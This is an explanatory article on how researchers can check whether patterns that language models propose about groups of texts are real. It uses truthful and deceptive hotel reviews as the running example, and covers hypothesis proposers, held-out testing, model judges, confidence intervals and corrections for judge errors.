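# Checking whether patterns that language models find in text are real when there is no answer key

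## How language models propose patterns in text, and why no answer key exists

Hypothesis generation from text is a way of exploring data. A researcher has texts that are grouped, dated or scored, and asks a large language model what distinguishes the groups or what changes over time. The model, called the proposer in this role, replies with hypotheses, which are ordinary sentences that each link some feature of the texts to a label, a group or a point in time. These sentences read well whether or not the data support them, so somebody has to decide which ones to believe.

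Social scientists often face that decision. They want to know how language varies with political affiliation, teaching quality or the attention a post receives. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) point out in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* that social scientists are less interested in prediction itself than in descriptions they can investigate further.

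People who audit AI systems have the same problem. They may have thousands of answers or transcripts and want to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of xAI's model Grok-4 with those of nine other leading models to the same prompts. They found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often. A false finding of this kind would lead engineers to investigate a behaviour that does not exist.

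### The hotel reviews

Several studies use the same collection of 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews, half truthful and half deceptive. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected the 800 positive reviews for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review that sounded real. The 400 truthful reviews are five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels, chosen to match the deceptive ones in length. The researchers excluded first-time reviewers, whose accounts are more likely to be fake. Two years later, Ott, Cardie and Hancock added 800 negative reviews by a similar procedure in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*.

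Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, asked four language models what sets the two groups apart. Three of the resulting hypotheses, slightly reworded, are:

- Truthful reviews give concrete geographic references and name local landmarks.
- Deceptive reviews dwell on luxury and high-end service.
- Deceptive reviews bring in family roles, such as a husband, to make an invented story plausible.

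All three hypotheses sound right, and it is easy to find a review that fits. One deceptive review that Ott and colleagues print opens with "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary". But the truthful review they print beside it names no landmark and calls the hotel's service "first class", which goes against the first two hypotheses. Single examples can't show whether the hypotheses are true, because the hypotheses are about how often a feature appears in each group. Even counting can't fully test the third, which also makes a claim about why the writer mentions a husband, because the text doesn't show the writer's reason.

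### The parts of a pipeline

Every study of this kind has texts, labels (here "truthful" and "deceptive") and a proposer, though studies may use different names for these parts. The proposer sees some of the labelled texts, or something derived from them, and writes hypotheses. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) require a valid hypothesis to be a sentence that lets one decide, for any text, which of the two classes it belongs to. "Deceptive reviews dwell on luxury" meets this requirement, while "Deceptive reviews feel different" does not.

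A judge, which can be a model or a person, then applies the hypothesis to one text at a time. For the luxury hypothesis, the judge decides whether each review dwells on luxury, and a yes counts as a guess that the review is deceptive. In many studies the judge is the same language model as the proposer, given a different prompt. This saves money, but the judge and the proposer then share whatever associations the model has learned about how liars write.

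The last part is held-out data, texts that the proposer never saw. A proposer can describe a coincidence in the reviews it was given, such as three fake reviews mentioning a spa, and that description will fail on new reviews. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split the Chicago reviews into at least 200 for generating hypotheses, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. They also tested on hotel reviews from other cities and websites, which is a harder test because a pattern can hold across the Chicago reviews but not elsewhere.

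### Four kinds of proposer

The simplest way to propose patterns is with a single prompt. According to Liu, Yu and He, such a prompt usually contains a description of the task, the requirements for a hypothesis, examples from each of the two groups, and formatting instructions. They drew 30 examples at random and asked for five hypotheses. Thirty reviews are less than 2% of the Chicago collection, so anything in the model's output about the rest is either extrapolated from those 30 or based on what the model had already learned about fake reviews.

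Generating hypotheses in a loop makes more use of the data. The judge applies the first hypotheses to labelled texts, and the proposer uses the results to write new ones. The feedback can be a ranking by accuracy or the texts that the current hypotheses got wrong. HypoGeniC, a method that many later studies build on, uses the errors. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics as feedback instead. For instance, one agent proposes that longer counterarguments are more persuasive. A second agent turns the claim into something measurable, tests it and returns the result, and the first agent revises the claim. The next round might test whether length matters once the number of citations is held fixed. Each round improves the fit to the labelled texts, but it can also fit patterns that appear in those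 texts only by chance.

The third kind leaves the search to statistics and uses the language model mainly to put the result into words. It relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many rarely active parts. As a language model reads, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder learns to rewrite *x* as a list *z*, usually a longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild from *z* an approximation *x̂* of the original. In one common version, training minimises

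‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in *z*, so a larger λ means more zeros. Each entry of *z* is an SAE feature. Because only a few can be active at once, a feature often comes to respond to one recognisable thing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the feature, which is a number, from the concept, which is a quality that people can describe in words. To get from features to concepts, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and asked for a label such as "mentions of dogs". Their autoencoder has 65,536 features, about 61,500 of which came with labels.

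To get hypotheses from the autoencoder, the researcher runs every review through it and looks for the features that best predict "deceptive". Xu and colleagues describe the usual selection step, a regression (LASSO) that pushes most weights to zero, leaving a short list of features. For each one, a language model compares texts that strongly activate the feature with texts that do not, and writes the difference down as a hypothesis. This method has the advantage of selecting features using all the labelled texts rather than a sample of 30. The correlation may still be an accident. Separately, the model's description of a feature may be wrong even when the correlation is sound. Peng and colleagues describe a direct check of the description, in which a model marks texts for the described concept and the researcher compares the marks with the feature's values.

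The three hypotheses about hotels come from a closely related method. Qu and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on single words and kept the 30 words that predicted the label in all ten rounds of training, including "Michigan", "luxury" and "husband". They then gave language models the word list, without any reviews, and asked what might explain the words. Only the words come from the data, so anything the hypotheses add to them is conjecture.

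The fourth kind of proposer summarises texts in stages when they are too long for the other methods to be convenient. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents being trained to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A model summarised each transcript in about 10,000 tokens, then summarised the 36 summaries from each training batch in another 10,000. A stronger model read 50 of these batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about how play changed over time. Each token in a batch summary stands for about 180 tokens in the transcripts. A hypothesis can therefore stem from something a summariser dropped, exaggerated or made up, and the model that writes the hypothesis has no way to notice.

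### Why nobody has the list of true reasons

Every hotel review has a label, but the labels don't show whether a proposed pattern is real. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that propose such patterns, represents a text *x* as having underlying properties *z* = *g*(*x*), on which the label depends through some rule, *y* = *f*(*z*). A hypothesis is a guess about *z* and *f*, but researchers have a record of only *x* and *y* for the hotel reviews.

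HypoBench includes the hotel reviews among its seven real-world tasks and says that the true hypotheses behind these tasks "remain unknown". Its worked example, about which of two tweets people will share more, lists the true features as "Unknown". For this reason, HypoBench also includes artificial datasets.

Without an answer key, a researcher cannot count the false hypotheses accepted or the true ones missed. As a rough substitute, Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a small model directly on the labels of their real-world tasks. It reached 84.7% accuracy on new texts from the same sources, 8.7 percentage points above the best set of written hypotheses. They take this as a possible sign of undiscovered patterns but call the evidence inconclusive. That seems fair, since a trained model can also use regularities that no one could put into a sentence.

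The problem is hard because many descriptions fit the same labels. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the example of coming home to a wet floor, which a leaking pipe explains as well as a spilled glass does. Similarly, there are several possible reasons why the word "Chicago" is more typical of the fake hotel reviews. Qu and colleagues suggest that fake reviews promote the brand by giving the hotel's full name. Ott's group found truthful reviews more specific about space and location, so perhaps a writer who has never seen the hotel has little to offer except the name of the city. Or the paid writers may have used the word because they had the hotel's name and website in front of them as they wrote. All three explanations predict more "Chicago" in the fake reviews, so the labels can't show which is right, and the third has nothing to do with lying. The problem is older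 than language models. Xu and colleagues recall a 2013 analysis in which talk of national parks predicted a US politician's party, because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

In many annotation tasks without an answer key, researchers pay people to write one. That works when people can recognize the right answer, but they mostly cannot tell which of these reviews are deceptive. Ott and colleagues asked three students to sort 160 of them into truthful and deceptive. Agreement among the three was barely better than chance, and one student marked fewer than 12% of the reviews as deceptive when half of them were.

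### Baseline accuracy, confidence intervals and p-values

The three student judges classified 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the reviews correctly. The baseline accuracy for comparison is the score achievable without the skill or hypothesis being tested. Half of the 160 reviews were deceptive, so random guessing would score about 50%. If 90% had been truthful, answering "truthful" every time would have scored 90%. When a language model sorts the reviews, the most useful baseline is its own accuracy without the hypothesis, which may already be better than chance.

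A score on 160 reviews is only an estimate of how the judge would do on reviews in general. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around it, by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* texts, a standard approximation is

*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

A p-value is instead the probability, assuming no skill, of a result at least as far from the baseline as the one observed. For judge 1, that is the chance that someone answering by coin toss would land at least as far from 80 correct answers, in either direction, as this student did.

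| Judge | Correct of 160 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 61.9% | 54% to 69% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 91 | 56.9% | 49% to 65% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 85 | 53.1% | 45% to 61% | 0.48 |

Only the first student did significantly better than chance at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The same calculation can test a hypothesis instead of a student. For example, a judge could mark every review that dwells on luxury as deceptive.

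The p-value of 0.10 is calculated by assuming that the student was guessing, so it is not the probability that the student was guessing. It also doesn't show that judge 2 has no skill. The interval from 49% to 65% is compatible with both chance and a useful ability, and 160 reviews are too few to tell them apart. With all 1,600 reviews, the margin of error would shrink from nearly 8 points either way to about 2.4, which is small enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 57% from the baseline.

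## What counts as a hallucinated pattern

As a working definition, a hallucinated pattern is a fabricated claim unrelated to the data. "Unrelated" can mean that nothing in the texts led the model to the claim, or that the texts don't support it. Either can be true without the other. For example, a model can repeat a claim about liars that it learned in training and happen to be right about these reviews. It can also base a claim on a close reading of 30 reviews and be wrong about the other 1,570.

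Ott and colleagues compared their results for the positive hotel reviews with older research on lying. Earlier studies had found that people use the first person singular less when they lie, apparently to distance themselves from what they say. In the hotel reviews, however, a high rate of "I" was among the strongest signs of deception. The researchers speculate that the paid writers stressed their own presence to seem credible. The deceptive reviews also exaggerated more, using more superlatives, as the older research would suggest.

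| | The data bear the claim out | The data do not bear the claim out |
|---|---|---|
| The data led the proposer to the claim | Deceptive reviews contain "I" more often | Truthful reviews contain the word "business" more often |
| The proposer brought the claim with it | Deceptive reviews contain more superlatives | Deceptive reviews contain "I" less often |

The columns follow the results of Ott and colleagues. The rows are guesses, since we can't tell from a hypothesis where it came from. A proposer who knew the psychology of lying would expect deceptive reviews to use "I" less, so the claim that they use it more often probably came from the reviews. The "business" claim could have come from the truthful review that Ott and colleagues print, whose writer mentions travelling for business and pleasure. Yet in their most accurate classifier, "business" was one of the 15 features that pointed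 most strongly to deception. A classifier weighs each word together with all the others, so only counting the word in the reviews could confirm that this claim is in the right column.

The claim that fake reviews contain more superlatives is the hard case. Suppose the reviews support it, but the model wrote it without drawing on them, because it had already learned that liars exaggerate. The claim is a hallucination if we judge it by origin, because the model would have written the same sentence if the labels had been swapped. But it is not a hallucination if we judge it by support, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether fake reviews contain more superlatives.

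A pattern's origin does matter to someone who wants to learn something new from the data. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) measures how surprising a correlation is. A language model predicts the correlation between two quantities, and the researcher compares the prediction with the observed value. For daily temperature and ice cream sales, the prediction is about 0.7, so an observed 0.8 is unsurprising. A large difference may be worth investigating. Origin also affects how far to trust the pipeline's next claim, because a prior assumption that happened to fit one dataset may not fit another. Patterns probably often come from such assumptions, since Liu, Yu and He found that even flipping the labels usually changes the performance of the resulting hypotheses very little.

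It seems best to keep the term "hallucinated pattern" for claims that the model made up and the data don't support, such as the claim that deceptive reviews contain fewer uses of "I". Under this definition, the superlatives claim is a true pattern that the model did not discover.

### Faults that are not hallucinations

A hypothesis can deserve rejection even though the model did not make it up. In the case of the "business" claim, the proposer correctly described the reviews it was given, but by chance those reviews weren't typical. Testing hypotheses on held-out data is the main protection against this. Anyone who tests many hypotheses also needs a stricter threshold, because about five in every hundred false ones will pass a test at p < 0.05.

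Held-out data don't help against a confounder, because it is usually present in the new texts too. In the positive half of the hotel reviews, paid online workers wrote all the deceptive reviews and TripAdvisor users wrote all the truthful ones, so any difference between the two groups can look like a sign of lying. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which tests discovery methods on artificial tables, includes decoys of this kind, which can correlate with a real cause but don't affect the outcome themselves. To detect a confounder, a researcher has to compare texts that are alike in the suspected third factor.

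Some hypotheses are too vague to be true or false. Yan and colleagues asked three developers of their Diplomacy environment whether they could apply each hypothesis to new examples easily and unambiguously. The instructions gave "Agent shows complex reasoning patterns" as an example of a bad hypothesis, and the agent stating its units' locations in coordinate format as an example of a good one. Two people can count coordinates and get the same number, but each has to decide what "complex" means. Researchers can check for vagueness by having several judges separately apply a hypothesis to the same texts and measuring how often they agree.

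Finally, a pattern can be true but useless. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that describes how two collections of texts differ, given a stated goal. In one example, a user compares high-scoring with low-scoring essays to learn about writing style. The claim that the first group "achieves higher scores" is valid because the user sorted the essays by score, but it doesn't help the user learn about style. Similarly, it would be true but useless to report that deceptive hotel reviews describe imaginary stays.

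A relevance score rates how closely a hypothesis relates to the researcher's goal. If the goal is to compare the style of two groups of essays, "write in first person" gets 2 points because it directly concerns style, and "use the word 'I'" gets 1 because it is only a clue to style. "Argue for abortion" gets 0, however much the groups differ on it, but it could get 2 from someone studying the essays' opinions. Better performance on a downstream task can also show that a pattern is useful, but only for the task the researcher chose.

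### Why definitions made for one document fit badly

The usual definitions of hallucination come from work on single texts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied the term to anything in a summary that the document doesn't support, even if it is true.

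Many researchers now distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the source can't verify. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. The first is a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document places it in Paris. The second is a summary of an article about Paris that adds an invented claim that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data.

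*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues that the common division into faithfulness and factuality confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. For example, if a prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt. This criticism is close to the distinction between origin and support.

This works well for a summary because a reader can compare each claim with a passage in the source. One sentence is enough to expose the Eiffel Tower error. But a hypothesis about a whole collection, such as that deceptive hotel reviews dwell on luxury, isn't stated in any of the reviews. Taken literally, the rule against unsupported additions would make every such hypothesis a hallucination, including the sound ones. A single review can't contradict the hypothesis either, since it is about frequency.

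Quotations are weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose that 30% of the reviews in each group dwell on luxury. The hypothesis is then false because the rate is the same in both groups, but 240 of the 800 deceptive reviews still fit it, enough to fill pages with convincing quotations.

A count has to take the place of the supporting passage. Zhong and colleagues define the validity of a hypothesis *h* about two groups of texts, A and B, as

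*V*(*h*) = average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over A − average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over B

where *T*(*h*, *x*) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of text *x*. If every answer is a plain yes or no, *V* is the prevalence difference. In the luxury example it is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Support therefore comes in degrees, unlike the location of the Eiffel Tower. A difference of one percentage point may be real and still too small to matter.

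Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose a definition that covers this case. They ask evaluators to specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in the model's output counts as true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Claims that nobody can evaluate, such as the vague hypotheses, count as unknown.

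For the hotel reviews, the reference world would be the whole labelled collection of 1,600, of which the model would see perhaps 30. If counts from the hotel reviews conflicted with what psychologists found elsewhere, the counts would take precedence. In the summarisation example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, the model sees the complete article, so a faithful description of the article is also true of the reference world. A faithful description of 30 reviews, however, can be false of the whole collection.

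Their definition depends only on whether a claim is false, so the superlatives claim passes and the "business" claim counts as a hallucination. That is reasonable for scoring outputs but less helpful for fixing a pipeline, because the fix depends on how the proposer arrived at the claim. More reviews would help if it had read too few, but probably not if it had ignored the ones it had.

### Support in the literature is a different thing

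Published research is another possible reference world. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests how well it works for biomedical hypotheses. The paper's benchmark, TruthHypo, gives a model two items, such as a chemical and a gene, and asks how they are related. The correct answers are relations from a database, extracted from scientific articles published from 2024 on. The model may consult only articles from before 2023. The researchers removed any pair that the older articles already linked and kept only relations that several newer articles reported. Adding pairs with no known relation brought the total to 2,024 test cases.

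TruthHypo has an answer key from later research. GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, chose the right relation 67% of the time when it could use both the older articles and the older part of the database.

The researchers then asked whether support in the older literature could identify the correct hypotheses. Their tool, KnowHD, splits a hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into single claims. It looks up relevant articles and database entries for each claim, and a language model decides whether they fully support it. The groundedness of hypothesis *h* is the supported share:

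groundedness(*h*) = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims in *h* and its reasoning)

A hypothesis with four supported claims out of five has a groundedness score of 80%. For the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on chemicals and genes was 60.96% overall and 72.77% among hypotheses that scored above 80%. Groundedness also helped the model choose among five candidate hypotheses when it had outside sources. Without them, a majority vote among the candidates did better than choosing by groundedness, at 61.86% against 59.83%.

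A smaller study with people gave weaker evidence. Two experts compared 54 pairs of freely worded hypotheses. Each pair had one hypothesis with high groundedness and one with low, and the experts picked the one they thought more likely to be true. They chose the better-grounded hypothesis 59.26% of the time. Xiong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027, which matches a one-sided test on 108 independent choices. But the experts judged the same pairs and agreed on 80% of them, so their choices weren't independent. With 54 pairs as the sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

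Even a strong result here would not carry over to a claim about a new dataset. The relations in TruthHypo should hold generally, so older research on the same genes is relevant evidence. But whether deceptive reviews in one collection contain more uses of "I" depends on who wrote them and why. Older studies would support the claim that the deceptive reviews contain fewer uses of "I", which is false. They would also support the claim that the deceptive reviews contain more negative emotion words. Among the positive reviews, the deceptive ones contain fewer, which is expected because their writers were paid to praise a hotel.

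There can also be no published findings about a pattern. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, which introduced HypoGeniC, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared their hypotheses about the hotel reviews with earlier findings. They list as new the hypothesis that truthful reviews mention the purpose of the trip, such as business or a vacation. A filter based on published support would tend to discard this hypothesis because it is new. Ott's group did find that the words "business" and "vacation" both pointed to deception in the same data, which is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. But a review can use either word without stating the purpose of the trip, so somebody has to apply the hypothesis to the reviews to test it.

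Recording the two kinds of support separately can help avoid confusing them. *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026) describes a pipeline for cell measurements that requires each hypothesis to cite at least one observation from the data and, in a separate field, at least one retrieved item. The software prevents invented references by rejecting citations to items that weren't in the prompt, but a cited observation may still not support the hypothesis.

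### The case for letting the model invent

Zhou and colleagues attribute HypoGeniC's success to the models' ability to "hallucinate" and combine potentially relevant concepts, not to memory of the right answers. They note that scientists do something similar, citing August Kekulé, who said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), a study of hypothesis generation in chemistry, goes further and classes all novel hypotheses as hallucinations, since nobody has observed them yet.

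*MOOSE-Chem* uses the word for anything new, which concerns only origin. Neither paper argues that a hypothesis should survive once the evidence goes against it. In HypoGeniC, each hypothesis *i* has a reward that decides whether it stays in the pool:

*r*ᵢ = accuracyᵢ + α√(log *t* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of labelled examples on which the pipeline has tried the hypothesis, accuracyᵢ is the share it got right, and *t* is the number of training examples processed so far. The constant α scales the second term, which is large for a hypothesis with few trials and shrinks with more trials. The pipeline therefore gives a newly invented hypothesis a chance, but keeps it in the long run only if it is accurate.

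In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) similarly concludes that speculation gains value only when grounding and explicit evaluation constrain it. His system pairs a speculative agent with one that checks ideas against the web.

It makes sense to check hypotheses after a model proposes them, because hypotheses about a collection of texts are unusually easy to test. The texts already exist and a judge can start reading at once, whereas a new hypothesis in chemistry may need months in a laboratory. In Zhong and colleagues' system, one model brainstorms 60 hypotheses from samples of the texts, and a second model then estimates the validity of each. Many of the 60 describe features that turn out to be no more common in the group they are supposed to characterise. Restricting the first model to what its sample clearly shows would prevent some of these failures,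 but it would also exclude some good guesses.

Invented patterns still cause problems. Testing 60 hypotheses on all 1,600 hotel reviews takes 96,000 judgements, and each additional false hypothesis could pass by chance. The tests also need some independence from the proposer. If the proposer and the judge both associate lying with exaggeration, the judge may label a review as exaggerated because it seems fake.

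Testing can only remove hypotheses. If the proposing model writes down only what it already believed, a perfect test will discard its false beliefs and keep the true ones, but any pattern the model did not expect will stay undiscovered. The check that matters for a single hypothesis is whether the texts support it. Researchers can check whether the pipeline as a whole draws its hypotheses from the texts or from the model's prior beliefs by changing the texts and seeing whether the hypotheses change too.

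## Testing whether the claim is true of the texts

A researcher can test a hypothesis about two groups of texts by asking the same yes-or-no question about each text in a sample and comparing how often the answer is yes in each group. The method goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 proposed the hypotheses in that study but was given only five texts from each group at a time, so a second model checked each hypothesis on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, by answering questions such as whether text A was more positive than text B. The team tried this on 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference between the groups. Off-the-shelf GPT-3 came close to the human description in 4 of the datasets without the check and in 17 with it.

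In 2023, Zhong and colleagues replaced the pairs with single texts and withheld half of each collection from the proposer to use for testing. Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same test. They got their figure of 20 percentage points for Grok-4 by having a model check every response for signs of clarifying an ambiguous question.

### Writing the question

The hypothesis "Truthful reviews mention the purpose of the trip" becomes the question "Does this review mention the purpose of the trip?" The question leaves out the group so that the judge can't tell which answer would support the hypothesis. It also leaves out comparisons, because nobody can tell from one review whether it is "more luxurious" than the others.

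Testing a hypothesis that contains two claims takes two questions. GPT-3 tended to write two-part hypotheses such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The 2022 system avoided these by cutting off each answer at the first comma or full stop.

The researcher also has to decide borderline cases before counting, such as whether one mention of a marble bathroom counts as dwelling on luxury. This matters because small changes to the question or the judge can change the result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models label texts from published social science studies, with five to seven prompts for each task. In 94.4% of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, the labels from at least one combination of model and prompt did show a significant difference.

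### Checking the quotations

Proposers often support a hypothesis with quotations. A program can search the texts for each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters, and check that it comes from the right group. A made-up quotation is a reason to distrust the rest of the answer, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

There is little data on how often proposers misquote. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied a diary app for people living with the effects of cancer, in which a language model describes patterns in a user's diary and adds advice from a cancer information website. Two developers checked 66 statements about the diaries and found that 79% matched the data. They also checked 31 pieces of advice and could not trace 22% of them to the website passages that the model had received. The model had the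 relevant data for 97% of the statements about diaries, so most of the errors were misreadings rather than gaps in the data. A person needs some time to check statements like these, but a program can check thousands of quotations in seconds.

### Choosing a judge

A program is the best way to check for features it can detect exactly, such as the word "I", because it is free and gives the same answer every time. The model that checked hypotheses in the 2022 study was less reliable than a simple rule even at detecting hyperlinks. But a search for "luxury" would miss a review that describes champagne on arrival, so checking for meaning requires a model or a person.

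Paying people to judge the texts is expensive. In the 2023 study, three crowd workers rated each text, and testing 21 hypotheses, each on fewer than 200 texts, cost about $1,500. Some questions also need expert knowledge, such as whether someone's account of taking a drug mentions psychedelics. A model can judge whole collections at much lower cost, but people then have to check a sample of its answers.

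Whoever judges whether a text shows the pattern should not see its label, because someone who knows that a review is fake may be quicker to find exaggeration in it. For the same reason, people who check a model's answers should give their own before seeing the model's. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the form for human labellers showed the model's verdict. The study could not rule out that this influenced them, because its sample gave only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

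Two judges can agree often by luck, especially about rare features. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each say yes to 20% of the reviews, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Low agreement often means the question is vague, but it can also mean people understand a word differently. One example from the 2022 paper is "offensive", a word on which people from different social backgrounds disagree.

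Two judges can make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them doesn't show that their labels are correct. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can bias later analyses even when accuracy and agreement are high. The bias depends partly on which texts the judge gets wrong.

### Calculating the difference

The judge answers the question for a random sample of held-out texts from each group. If the answer is yes for a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ texts in one group and a share *p*₂ of *n*₂ texts in the other, the prevalence difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

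(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Suppose 30% of 200 deceptive reviews dwell on luxury, compared with 20% of 200 truthful ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 18.4, which excludes zero.

### How judge errors change the result

The interval allows for the luck of the sample but not for the judge's mistakes. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity (*se*) is the share of texts with the feature that the judge recognises, and specificity (*sp*) is the share of texts without it for which the judge correctly says no. If the true rate in a group is *r*, the judge will on average report

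observed rate = *se* × *r* + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − *r*) = (*se* + *sp* − 1) × *r* + (1 − *sp*)

If *se* and *sp* are the same in both groups, the last term cancels out when we subtract one rate from the other:

observed difference = (*se* + *sp* − 1) × true difference

For example, suppose the true rates are 30% and 20%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The judge's rates are then 31% and 24%, which are both too high, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 7. With 200 reviews in each group, the interval now runs from −1.7 to 15.7, so the test misses a real pattern. Error rates that are the same in both groups can hide a real difference, but they can't create a false one as long as the judge is better than chance.

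Errors that differ between the groups can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 20% of the reviews in both groups dwell on luxury, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 in both. Its specificity is 0.9 for truthful reviews but only 0.8 for deceptive ones, perhaps because it mistakes their gushing tone for luxury. The judge then labels 24% of truthful reviews and 32% of deceptive ones as dwelling on luxury. With 750 reviews in each group, the confidence interval around this false 8-point difference runs from 3.5 to 12.5 points. Adding more reviews would narrow the interval without correcting the difference. Hiding which reviews are deceptive wouldn't correct it either, because the judge would still see the gushing tone in the text.

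When two groups A and B have the same true rate *r*, the false difference is

(*se*_A − *se*_B) × *r* + (*sp*_B − *sp*_A) × (1 − *r*)

For rare features, a gap in specificity therefore distorts the result more than an equal gap in sensitivity. In the luxury example, the 0.1 gap in specificity creates 8 points, whereas the same gap in sensitivity would create only 2.

### How often judges mislead

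Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 comparisons, such as whether the British Conservative Party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. They ran each test with human labels and again with labels from each model. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed another 4%. Random labels produced false differences only 8% of the time, so GPT-4o's errors were probably often unequal between the groups being compared.

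These figures may overstate the problem for a current judge, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and larger models did better in the study, though with diminishing returns. A few changed labels can also push a borderline result across the significance threshold. But in one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

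A judge can also get the direction of a difference wrong, even when the interval around its estimate excludes zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two other models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral's marks put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval from 7.9 to 17.3. Mistral's *se* + *sp* − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing.

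Errors are not always so unequal. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) measured how often a model's labels differed from those of people in various demographic groups. In two of three datasets, the error rate did not depend on the group. In the third, the model's labels differed from those of Black annotators 38% of the time, and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time.

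The 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues shows how far a model's estimates can be from those of people. The paper gives both for five hypotheses, here in percentage points:

| Hypothesis | Difference according to people | Difference according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants argue for fair treatment more often than Trump's | 16 | 35 |
| Trump's speeches refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Obama's | 9 | 19 |
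| Texts that one model gets wrong and another gets right are more often informal | 8 | 24 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada | 16 | 38 |
| Happy moments described by women mention children or family more often than those described by men | 8 | 11 |

The model's estimate is higher every time. Unequal errors may be one reason, but the two estimates also come from different texts. The model judged the half of the data that the proposer had used, and the system kept only hypotheses that did very well on that half, which favours overestimates. People judged the held-out half, where careless answers from crowd workers would shrink the difference. People can also make unequal errors, and the paper warns that raters who associate women's activities with family could produce a false difference in the last row.

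### Correcting the errors with human labels

If people label a small random sample, a researcher can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (observed rate + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

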